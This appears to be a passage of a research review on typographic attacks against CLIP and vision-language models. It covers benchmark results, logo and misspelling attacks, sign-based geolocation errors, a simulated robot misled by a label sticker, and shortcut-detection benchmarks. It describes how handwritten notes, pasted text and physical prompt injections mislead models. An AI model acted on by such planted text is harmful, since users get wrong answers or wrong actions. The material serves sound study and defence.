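| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% | 66.8% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% | 62.5% |
| DataComp, largest pool | 79.3% | 68.4% | 60.4% |

These accuracies are for images with handwritten words. OpenAI's model has the lowest accuracy in every column, although all fifteen models score between 96% and 100% with the word hidden. OpenAI's model also scores below the LAION-2B model on PAINT and RTA-100, so this order doesn't depend on the choice of photographs.

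The ViT-B/32 column includes the two models that Lin and colleagues compared, and two of the DataComp models appear to have been in both studies as well. Putting the results side by side shows how loosely they are related:

| Model | Similarity of a drawn word to its text | SCAM accuracy, handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp, unfiltered, 128 million pairs | 0.268 | 89.8% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.317 | 60.8% |
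| DataComp, unfiltered, 1.28 billion pairs | 0.338 | 88.7% |
| LAION-2B ViT-B/32 | 0.368 | 74.7% |

The two tests measure different things. On SCAM, a model makes a mistake when

$$
v\cdot t_{\text{word}} > v\cdot t_{\text{object}}
$$

where *v* is the vector of the photograph and the two *t* vectors belong to the labels. A word on a blank background tests only the left side, in an image with no object to compete. Suppose one model gives a clock with a "taxi" note a similarity of 0.28 to "taxi" and 0.26 to "clock", while another gives it 0.31 and 0.34. The second model matches the written word more strongly, yet it answers "clock". (These numbers are invented.) Some models also give higher similarities to everything, so a raw value of 0.368 in one model may be no more impressive than 0.317 in another.

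On digital versions of the photographs, with the words in a clean font, the LAION-2B ViT-B/32 scored 56.2% and OpenAI's scored 33.6%. This gap is wider than with handwriting, which is evidence against the idea that LAION models read large printed words well but struggle with handwriting. It seems more likely that objects contribute more to the LAION model's similarities, relative to words, than they do in OpenAI's model. Checking this would require the similarities themselves, but the published table gives only accuracies.

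Reading tests also suggest that CLIP models that read words better are not necessarily easier to mislead with them. In *Dyslexify*, ViT-bigG read photographed words much better than ViT-B did. Yet the LAION-2B versions of these architectures that Westerhoff and colleagues tested had similar scores on SCAM, 70.9% for ViT-bigG and 69.2% for ViT-B. This is only a rough comparison, because the reading test used other photographs and may not have used exactly the same models. A better experiment would use the same photographs to test whether a model can identify both the word on the note and the object in the picture. Teker and colleagues did this with coloured words, but not with objects.

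OpenAI's low scores also count against the idea that filtering with CLIP is the main cause of the weakness, because OpenAI chose its image-text pairs with search queries, before any CLIP model existed to score them. The company never released the data, so outsiders can't measure how often its captions repeat the words in the images. MetaCLIP, which follows OpenAI's published description of its selection, has the second-lowest score for two of the three architectures but does well for the third.

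### Size, position and choice of word

Across the 99 models, accuracy on SCAM falls as the note takes up more of the picture. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) likewise found that the size, colour and opacity of the letters affect results in large vision-language models.

Lin and colleagues measured the area of words that appear in both a LAION image and its caption, and found that larger text did not usually go with a higher CLIP score. Some image-caption pairs with small text scored very high. They suggest that the text's content and the input resolution may matter more than its size. In their test with blank backgrounds, the models gave longer words higher similarity scores than shorter ones, possibly because a long word is easier to tell from others.

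Patch size has no consistent effect on accuracy on SCAM, although a network that divides the image into smaller patches might be expected to read small letters better. Among the LAION-2B models, ViT-B/32, which has the largest patches, is the most accurate at 74.7%, but ViT-bigG/14, which has the smallest, comes second at 70.9%. Input resolution has no consistent effect either. Raising it from 224 to 336 pixels lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 40.1% to 33.9%, while raising it from 224 to 512 pixels increased that of SigLIP's ViT-B/16 from 81.4% to 85.7%.

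The position and angle of the text can also affect how well an attack works. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues pasted text and logos at various places in an image and found that the top edge worked best, especially its centre. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), written instructions still worked when tilted by 20 degrees, but much less often at 45 degrees, an angle at which people can read easily. Viewing the text from up to 60 degrees to the side made little difference. These tilt and viewing-angle tests used instructions to a language model, so the exact angles may not apply to a single word and CLIP.

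Some written words change the model's answer much more often than others. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, tested 579 one-word class names on 30,940 ImageNet photographs that a model trained on LAION-2B had classified correctly. They wrote the word eight times in yellow on each photograph. Some words made the model switch to the class they named on fewer than 5% of the photographs, and others did so on more than 20%. The model also sometimes switched to a class other than the one written.

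A word also succeeded more often when the original photograph already had a high similarity to it, and less often when the model had been confident of the right answer. Choosing the word for each image by similarity raised the success rate by 21% over random assignment. This fits the formula for the mistake, because a word with a higher similarity to the image has a smaller gap to close.

Lemesle and colleagues had found no effect of similarity, but they used Word2Vec to measure similarity in meaning. Wang and colleagues used CLIP's own similarities, which measure how close CLIP is to choosing each wrong class before a word is added to the image. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) applied a related idea to GPT-4V and other early large vision-language models by asking the model itself to suggest a misleading class.

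The effect of the number of words is harder to determine. Goh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used eight copies, while each SCAM photograph has one note, but the studies also differ in their word lists, models and number of possible answers. To isolate the effect, someone would have to vary the number of copies while keeping the total area of the text the same.

### Logos and misspelled words

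Web pages are full of brand names and logos, so CLIP may have learned to associate these with captions just as it does ordinary words. Qraitem and colleagues searched CC12M for marks that could mislead a model without containing the exact name of a class. They used CLIP to find images of graphics and collected about 87,000 candidates. They then used a text-recognition program to help sort the candidates into graphics without text, graphics with text, and plain text.

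They then pasted each candidate mark onto ten images per class and kept the marks that most often changed the model's answer to a chosen class. The tasks were to identify a person's gender, their age group or whether they were smiling, the model of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken. Each mark covered about a tenth of the image. To rule out mistakes caused by covering something important, they counted only images that the model still classified correctly when a blank patch covered the same area. They measured the final success rates on new images.

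Plain text was the most effective, with success rates of up to about 90%, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Combining text with a graphic raised the rate to nearly 100% in some cases. The marks were selected because they worked, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary logo causes an error.

Text could work even when it only loosely matched the class name. "J^P^N" moved pictures towards "Japan", and "senors" moved them towards "senior". This is consistent with the neurons that respond to spelling. The graphics without text more often shared a visual feature with the class, such as red-and-white designs for Japan and brown logos for brown hair. A red circle may therefore work because it looks like the Japanese flag, which has little to do with reading.

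OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable model in Qraitem and colleagues' study, and SigLIP and LLaVA were moderately less so. Marks found with one model often worked on others, though less well on SigLIP. Qraitem and colleagues also report that larger CLIP models were more vulnerable to text, whereas Westerhoff and colleagues found no relation with size. The two results may be compatible, because Qraitem and colleagues compared ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and the larger models also have smaller patches.

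### Language models with a CLIP encoder

In LLaVA, a family of open large vision-language models, one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders turns the picture into vectors, and a language model uses them to answer questions about the picture. Westerhoff and colleagues gave the SCAM photographs to several versions of LLaVA and eight other models and asked which of two things each photograph showed, with the two answers in random order.

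| Model | Word hidden | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
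| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

B stands for billions of parameters. The figures for GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) are for models that are now several generations old.

The LLaVA results are the most informative, because all three versions use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. This encoder chose the object in only 33.9% of the photographs when used alone for zero-shot classification, while the LLaVA version with a 34-billion-parameter language model answered correctly for 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, even when the written word scores as more similar to the image than the object's name does. LLaVA receives more of this output than ordinary CLIP classification uses, including vectors for the individual patches.

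Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can make up for a weak image encoder. However, the middle-sized versions of LLaVA and Gemma do no better than the smallest, while the largest do much better. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model also does worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. The LLaVA versions use language models from different developers, so differences in training may partly explain why the largest does so much better.

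The larger LLaVA also reads text better. The 34B version scores 69.3% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, while the smaller ones score between 63.8% and 66.9%. In this family, the model that reads text best is also the one that written words mislead least. A language model can take into account that the question is about an object, whereas CLIP only compares similarities. The pattern may not hold for every kind of attack, since an earlier study by Kimura and colleagues, which *SCAM* cites, found that models with better text recognition were more likely to follow instructions hidden in an image.

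The role of the encoder is less clear. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the weakness of the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models to vulnerable encoders, particularly OpenAI's. But Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, and SigLIP models do well on SCAM when used on their own. The researchers also trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 with a different encoder, which alone scores 74.8% with handwritten words, compared with 33.9% for OpenAI's. The new LLaVA was no more robust:

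| Encoder in LLaVA 1.5, 7B | Word hidden | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 97.2% | 54.7% |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14 | 89.7% | 45.5% |

The new version also did worse on most other tests, perhaps because the researchers kept the training settings designed for the original encoder. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a robust encoder would help if the settings were tuned for it. But it shows that an encoder's own score on SCAM is a poor predictor of how a language model using it will behave.

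Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference to the models' answers.

### Tests of models from 2026

Published tests of more recent models measure other tasks. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to estimate where a photograph was taken. They used an image editor to change the signs in 5,111 street scenes and other photographs. One version had the selected text removed, and others had text that suited the place, unrelated text, or the name of a place on another continent.

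The median error rose from 282 km on the original photographs to 1,347 km with the false place names. Part of this increase came from removing the original signs, which had helped the models. Compared with the version without text, false place names added 1,577 km to the average error, unrelated text added 959 km, and suitable text reduced the error by 379 km. The unrelated text also gave a clue to the location, because the researchers had asked for it to be in another language or script.

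To see whether the models followed the signs, Li and colleagues checked how often an estimate fell within 50 km of the false place, using the roughly one third of scenes for which they could locate that place on a map. The share was 8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.8% for GPT-5.4, and ranged from 6.5% to 20.1% across all 20 models. Larger models didn't always handle the false names better. Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters was more accurate than the 30-billion version on the original photographs, but less accurate when the signs showed false names.

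These figures can't be compared directly with SCAM's because a sign is usually good evidence of where a photograph was taken. A model that relies on a misleading sign makes a more understandable mistake than one that labels a clock as a taxi.

In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models read, using 300 images in which two phrases overlap letter by letter, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Asked to transcribe all the text, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each copied more than 96% of the outlined phrases exactly. They read none of the shaded phrases, while people read 96.3% of them. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the three models read at least 95% of the shaded phrases.

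Sharp lettering can thus keep a model from reading other writing that it can read when that writing appears alone. İncidelen and colleagues did not test whether sharp lettering also keeps models from recognizing objects. But if these models do well on photographs like SCAM's, it is probably not because they can't read sharp words.

### A robot that picks up the label

A robot can act on CLIP's mistake. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied this in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to another place. The original robot used an object detector that written words don't mislead, so the researchers added CLIP. The detector still located the objects. CLIP then compared each one with the name of the target object, and the robot accepted any object with a similarity above 0.28.

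The researchers placed a sticker with the name of the wanted object along the robot's route, closer to the start than the object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (68%). It took the sticker in 37 of these. In the other three it took a knife that stood in front of the sticker, because the part of the image that CLIP examined included the writing.

The 59 trials come from a set of 1,199. Without a sticker, the robot completed the whole task in 10 of the 1,199 and failed only at the final step, putting the object down, in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu excluded the rest so that they could attribute any change to the sticker, but this left a small group of tasks that were easy for the robot. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the robot behaved as it had without the sticker. The researchers attribute these failures to the viewing angle or to something blocking the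 sticker, which kept the sticker's similarity below the threshold.

The robot's decision rule makes the attack easier than it is on SCAM. In a SCAM attack, the written word has to get a higher similarity score than the object in the same picture, whereas the sticker only had to pass a fixed threshold before the robot saw the real object. The robot then stored the label in its map of the home and didn't check it again, so in some trials it moved away and later returned to the sticker.

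Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. Correct objects scored only 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25, so a much higher threshold would have rejected correct objects. Iranmanesh and Liu expected a sticker to score about as high as the object it names. It could score even higher, since words on blank backgrounds had an average similarity of 0.317 in the OpenAI model that Lin and colleagues tested.

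## When written words are legitimate evidence

If a robot is asked for a cup and brings a sticker that says "cup", it has failed the user, but it is less clear that CLIP itself made an error. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a caption for the apple labelled "iPod" could well mention the iPod.

### What a perfect caption matcher would answer

The contrastive loss gives this defence some support. If training made the loss as small as it could possibly be, the similarity between an image *x* and a caption *t* would satisfy

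$$
s\,v\cdot t = \log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}
$$

Here *p*(*x* | *t*) is the probability of the image among images with caption *t*, and *p*(*x*) is its probability among all images. Since *p*(*x*) is the same for every class, zero-shot classification would choose the caption that makes the image most probable.

Suppose 60% of images captioned "apple" show the fruit, compared with 0.1% of those captioned "iPod". Seeing the fruit then favours "apple" by a factor of 600. Suppose also that the word "iPod" appears in 30% of images captioned "iPod" and 0.001% of those captioned "apple". Seeing the word then favours "iPod" by a factor of 30,000. If the two captions are equally likely to begin with and the clues are independent given the caption, an image with both has 50 to 1 odds of being captioned "iPod", or a probability of 98%.

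These percentages are invented, but a product name rarely appears in pictures of anything else, so it is strong evidence about the caption. A model that matched web captions perfectly could therefore give the same answer as CLIP. The clues may not be independent, though. A handwritten note on a piece of fruit is probably weaker evidence of an iPod than the name printed on a box, and a better model would have learned the difference.

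The test also doesn't let CLIP choose the best description, "an apple with a note saying iPod", because the only options are "apple" and "iPod".

### Adding the missing description

In 2021, soon after Goh and colleagues published their study, Rohin Shah suggested in his *Alignment Newsletter* that CLIP might represent the whole scene correctly, but that the list of classes hid this. The writer Gwern Branwen then pointed him to a Twitter thread by Noa Nabeshima and a YouTube video, in which better descriptions made the attack much less effective. Shah gave no figures, but he took this as proof that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

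A simplified calculation shows how this could work. In the earlier example, the labelled apple had a similarity of 0.27 to "apple" and 0.30 to "iPod". Suppose the text encoder represented "an apple with a note saying iPod" by averaging the vectors for "apple" and "iPod" and rescaling the result to length 1. If the cosine between those two vectors is 0.7, the image's similarity to the new description is

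$$
\frac{0.27+0.30}{\sqrt{2+2\times 0.7}} \approx 0.309
$$

By the same rule, "an iPod with a note saying iPod" stays at 0.30, so the description with the apple scores higher. If the image had a similarity of 0.22 to "banana", the description of a banana with the same note would score 0.282 and also lose. The correct description scores highest because both the fruit and the word in the image raise its score.

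*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* measured the effect on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with the name of a random wrong class printed on it. The study used descriptions such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it" and reported gains of 30% for a Base-sized CLIP model and 58% for a Large one. Lemesle and colleagues also quoted the printed word in their descriptions, which reduced its influence but did not remove it. In both studies, whoever wrote the descriptions had to know the misleading word in advance.

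CLIP's image encoder never receives the descriptions, so they can't change its attention, and the better answers must come from information already in the image vector. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* concludes that the descriptions do guide the encoder's attention, because heat maps of the relevant image regions shift from the cat's face to the printed word when the description changes. But these maps show which regions contribute to the image's similarity with a particular description.

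Large vision-language models process the question and the picture together. In the same study, the average accuracy loss caused by added words fell from 42.07 to 13.90 percentage points when prompts asked these models for a fuller description of the image. Asking for a description seems to work better than warning the model about typographic attacks, which had little effect in *SCAM*, though the two studies used different images and models.

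### Task bias

The labelled apple supports at least two tasks, naming the object and reading the word. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, studied which task CLIP's answer fits when the user doesn't specify one. They took photographs from OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million images, and gave CLIP two correct answers for each. For a photograph of a building with a sign, one answer might name the building and the other a word on the sign. When a picture contained several objects, they used the one that took up the most space.

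| Comparison | Images | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Object or written word | 175,335 | 50.3% object, 49.7% word |
| Object or action | 8,611 | 48.7% object, 51.3% action |
| Action or written word | 56,027 | 43.7% action, 56.3% word |

The shares come from held-out test images from each set. They suggest that CLIP does not generally give words more weight than objects in ordinary photographs. A sticky note with a large, clear word on it is an unusual case.

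But for individual images, CLIP usually gave one answer a much higher score than the other. Menon and colleagues call this *task bias*. The bias was hard to predict, and CLIP sometimes chose a small piece of text over a large object. The way CLIP's scores are scaled may make the preference look stronger than it is. If the researchers used the usual softmax with a scale of 100, a difference of only 0.03 in similarity would give one answer a probability of 95%.

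Task bias can also cause mistakes on pictures without writing. CLIP classified an ImageNet photograph of a baseball player as "swing", apparently because the player was swinging a bat. Menon and colleagues regard typographic attacks as one kind of *ambiguity attack*, in which someone changes a picture so that the model's answer fits a different task.

They then tried to specify the task by adding a prefix such as "This is a photo of text that reads" to both answers. The table shows the change in how often CLIP chose the intended kind of answer.

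| Intended answer | Alternative | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Written word | Object | +11% |
| Written word | Action | +14.7% |
| Action | Written word | +7.3% |
| Action | Object | +29.6% |
| Object | Written word | −9.2% |
| Object | Action | −37.5% |

Menon and colleagues conclude that prefixes don't steer CLIP consistently. In their results, though, the prefixes for words and actions always helped, and only those for objects backfired. A different wording might have worked better for objects.

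These results are consistent with the success of fuller descriptions. Adding the same prefix to both answers often changes their text vectors in similar ways, so much of its effect on the comparison can cancel out. A fuller description such as "An apple with a note saying iPod" specifies which word names the object and which is written on the note.

Steering the image encoder worked much better. For each task, Menon and colleagues trained a small set of numbers, added either as a border around the picture or as an extra vector in the sequence of patches, and left CLIP unchanged. With a vector trained to favor objects, CLIP chose the object over the written word for 99.5% of test images. With one trained to favor text, it chose the word for 99.2%. The object vector also raised accuracy on a separate object-recognition test from 20.5% to 27.5%, and a one-pixel border raised it to 37.3%.

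It is uncertain how well this would work against an attack. The object labels in OpenImages come from a fixed list of categories, while the written words can be anything, so the extra vector could have learned to favour typical category names over other words. That would not help with the labelled apple, since "iPod" is also the name of an object. For photographs of objects with misleading notes, the researchers compared only where the model's attention went, and found that it shifted between the object and the note as intended.

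### Tasks that depend on reading

In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues included tests that a model can't do well on without reading. Rendered SST-2 consists of images of sentences from film reviews, and the model has to decide whether each sentence is positive or negative. In Hateful Memes, the model has to decide whether a picture with a caption printed on it is hateful. The same words can be harmless on one picture and insulting on another, so the model needs both the words and the picture.

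Reading also helps with many everyday searches, such as finding a book by the title on its cover. Lin and colleagues, who criticize parrot captions, acknowledge that slogans and brand logos convey part of their meaning through text.

A correct written label can help CLIP even when the task is to name an object. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort added the handwritten name of the right class to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. The influence of written words that makes CLIP call an apple an iPod can also correct its mistakes when the labels are right.

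To see how learning to read affects other abilities, Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a vision-language model that can answer questions, write captions and search for images. They trained it on different sets of three million LAION pairs, then trained it further on each task. VQAv2 contains questions about ordinary photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs. COCO and TextCaps test whether the model can find the right image for a description, and the TextCaps descriptions refer to text in the image.

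| First training set | VQAv2 | TextVQA | COCO | TextCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 71.1% | 15.4% | 48.9% | 56.3% |
| No image contains text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| Every image contains text | 68.9% | 19.1% | 42.9% | 70.1% |
| Every image contains text, but no caption repeats it | 71.1% | 14.0% | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Overlap rate of at least 50% | 67.0% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 65.2% |
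| Overlap rate of 100% | 66.2% | 18.5% | 33.6% | 61.8% |

Training only on images with text raised accuracy on TextVQA by 3.7 points and lowered it on VQAv2 by 2.1, compared with training on the random sample. Image search performance changed more, rising 13.8 points on TextCaps and falling 6.0 on COCO.

The benefit for reading disappeared when the captions didn't repeat the text in the images. BLIP then did about as well on TextVQA as a model trained on images without text. It therefore seems to learn to read mainly from captions that repeat printed words, the same captions that harm object recognition in CLIP.

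Adding more of these captions did not always help. The best TextVQA result, 21.1%, came from pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.2 when the researchers painted out all the text. With a threshold of 0.3, accuracy dropped to 18.4% on TextVQA and to 64.2% on VQAv2. Lin and colleagues conclude that a training set needs a careful mix of both kinds of pair.

### The user has already set the task

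"iPod" is still not a good answer for the labelled apple. The experiments on task bias were designed so that both answers were correct, but of the two captions here, only "a photo of an apple" is true. It may not be the most complete description possible, but it is on the list. A person would also understand the task if a user supplied a list of objects and asked which one was in the photograph.

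The defence based on captions explains why CLIP gives the wrong answer, but the user wanted to know what the picture shows, not how often such pictures are captioned "iPod" on the web.

CLIP's output also doesn't show that the answer came from the writing. When Goh and colleagues printed "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A user who saw only these probabilities would assume that the model had identified the object with high confidence. A more even split could have prompted someone to check the picture.

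The weakness is also easy to exploit. OpenAI pointed out that an attacker needs only pen and paper, and Goh and colleagues note that even a six-year-old could do it. In the household scenario that Iranmanesh and Liu describe, a visitor with a few minutes in the home would only need to guess what kinds of things people ask the robot to fetch, such as cups or bottles, and leave a printed label on a table or the floor. The robot's software does not record whether the name it gives an object came from the object's appearance or from writing.

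### When a word counts as a shortcut

The calculation with captions can be adapted to the user's task. For someone who wants to know whether an object is an iPod or an apple, the weight that the written word deserves is

$$
\frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{the object is an iPod})}{p(\text{word} \mid \text{the object is an apple})}
$$

These probabilities refer to the images the user will classify, which may differ greatly from those on the web. In a shop's product photographs, the ratio could be very large, because the name on a box usually matches its contents. If people choose the words without regard to the objects, the ratio is 1 and the word should not affect the classification. If an attacker always writes a wrong name, the word "iPod" is evidence against an iPod.

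Users will rarely know this ratio, but they can test for a shortcut with pairs of images. A written word acts as a shortcut when all three of these conditions hold:

1. The correct answer to the user's question doesn't depend on the word.
2. The model answers correctly when the word is covered.
3. The model answers incorrectly when the word is visible.

The second condition excludes cases where the model couldn't have answered without reading. If a jar labelled "salt" contains sugar, the label will mislead the model, but it would mislead a person too, because salt and sugar look much the same.

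| Question | Picture | How to judge the word |
|---|---|---|
| What object is this? | An apple with an "iPod" note | A shortcut if it changes a correct answer |
| Which book is this? | A book cover | Evidence, because the answer depends on the title |
| Is this meme hateful? | A photograph with a printed caption | Evidence, because the caption is part of the meaning |
| What is in the jar? | White powder labelled "salt" | Evidence, though the label may be wrong |
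| Where is this street? | A street with a sign | Evidence, unless the model can place the street without it |

The SCAM photographs allow this test because each has one version with the handwritten word visible and one with it covered. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was 99.1% accurate with the word covered and 40.1% accurate with it visible, so the word must have acted as a shortcut in at least 59% of the photographs. The test needs misleading words because correct labels like Fort's would hide the model's reliance on reading.

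The first condition can be hard to apply to image search because people can type the same query for different purposes. Someone who types "iPod" may want photographs of the device, or may be just as happy with an old advertisement that shows only the name. A picture of the apple labelled "iPod" would be a mistake in the first case and perhaps a reasonable result in the second.

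## Whether standard spurious-correlation benchmarks detect reliance on written words

Most research on shortcuts uses test sets such as Waterbirds rather than SCAM, and a model can do well on those test sets while relying heavily on written words. But classifiers have used text as a shortcut in two standard image collections. One classifier used a photographer's tag to recognise horses, and many others use a watermark to recognise cardboard boxes.

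### What a test set needs to reveal a shortcut

A test set has to meet two conditions. The feature must vary independently of the class, so that it is misleading in some of the images, and the researchers must score those images separately. The second condition matters because misleading images are usually rare. If a share *q* of the images carry a misleading word, the average accuracy is

$$
A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{covered}} + q\,A_{\text{visible}}
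$$

In *SCAM*, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 99.14% with the word covered and 40.14% with it visible. The table shows what its average would be in test sets with different shares of misleading words:

| Images with a misleading word | Average accuracy | Accuracy on those images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.5% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 96.2% | 40.1% |
| 15% | 90.3% | 40.1% |

An average of 98.5% would not suggest a serious weakness. The average also hides differences between models. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 62.5% with the words visible, 22 points more than OpenAI's. But if 1% of the images had misleading words, its average would be 98.7%, only 0.2 points higher than OpenAI's.

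A test set doesn't need many misleading images if it has labels for them. If 1% of a 10,000-image set is misleading, those 100 images give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 40% from 99%.

These figures illustrate how averages work and are not an estimate for ImageNet. SCAM offers only two answers, and one is always the written word. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most words in photographs don't name any of them.

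In real photographs, text that correctly names the object could further hide CLIP's reliance on written words. In the LAION pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted by hand, objects appeared with matching text about twice as often as with unrelated text. If matching text raises accuracy, as Fort's handwritten labels did, the gain could cancel the loss from misleading text when accuracy is averaged over all images.

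### Waterbirds, CelebA and the ImageNet variants

Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, meet both conditions for the features they were built around. OpenAI and others have also tested CLIP on variants of ImageNet that change the kind of picture, but results on these are usually reported as a single average.

| Test set | What varies | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water in the background | Four groups |
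| CelebA | Gender, when the task is to recognise blond hair | Four groups |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected much like the originals | Average |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings instead of photographs | Average |
| ImageNet-R (Rendition) | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions | Average |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | Average |

None of the standard spurious-correlation benchmarks defines groups by written text. Some of the cartoons in ImageNet-R probably contain writing, but the benchmark doesn't score those images separately.

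CLIP looks very robust to changes in style and background on some of these tests, but that doesn't guarantee it is robust to text. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compared OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with a similar vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was 6.3 percentage points lower on the depictions in ImageNet-R than on photographs, while the other model's was 53.2 points lower. When objects appeared on backgrounds from random classes instead of their own class, CLIP lost 3.7 points and the other model lost 6.5. But on SCAM, the same CLIP model chose the written word more often than the object.

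CounterAnimals, a newer benchmark, tests CLIP on animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* objects that the benchmark measures only accuracy and implicitly attributes every drop to the background. If the photographs with uncommon surroundings also contained more signs or watermarks, accuracy alone could not show whether these contributed to the drop.

OpenAI's original evaluation of CLIP included images of text, in tests such as Rendered SST-2, but a model scores well on these tests by reading the text, so they can't show when reading causes errors.

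### Horses with a source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs in categories such as "person", "car" and "horse". In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that both did very well on its test images. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an earlier technique that summarises the statistics of small image regions.

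To see what each classifier relied on, they used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. If *f*(*x*) is the score for "horse" and *R*ₚ is the share assigned to pixel *p*, then

$$
\sum_p R_p = f(x)
$$

A heat map of these shares showed that the neural network relied on the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner of some pictures, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from Flickr, and horse pictures were especially likely to have a copyright watermark.

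Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The benchmark failed to meet the first condition because the tag appeared with horses in both the training and test images, so relying on it improved the score. Scoring horses with and without the tag separately would have given a clue, but the clearest evidence came from a picture outside the collection, a car with a horse photographer's tag.

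Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by similarity. For horses, the groups showed four strategies: recognising a horse and rider, recognising hurdles and other riding equipment, finding the tag in upright pictures, and finding it in wide pictures. Researchers can use such a method to find features to test that they hadn't thought of.

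### ImageNet-W and the carton watermark

ImageNet has a similar flaw in its "carton" class. Many of the training photographs have a Chinese watermark across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact person there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that several other classes contain such watermarks, and that carton pictures often have a web domain or a date in the bottom right corner. VGG16, an older classifier trained on ImageNet, uses the watermarks to recognise cartons.

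None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, has the watermark, so a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can't benefit from it there. The model recognises only 48% of cartons, compared with 76% of all images. The low score may have meant that the model relied on the watermark, but it could also have meant that cartons are hard to recognise.

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W (W for "watermark") to test this. They printed a half-transparent white watermark across the middle of every validation image. It consists of the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times. They then measured two changes:

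- The change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes shows how much the watermark disrupts classification in general.
- The change in accuracy on cartons shows whether the model treats the watermark as evidence of a carton, in which case accuracy rises.

Because every image exists with and without the watermark, ImageNet-W meets both conditions for detecting a shortcut.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
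|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| CLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 76.6% | −3.8 | +12 |

CLIP depends on the watermark less than most of the models Li and colleagues tested, which lost 10.7 percentage points on average and gained 26.7 on cartons. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with similar watermarks in LAION, which could explain why CLIP models gain on cartons at all.

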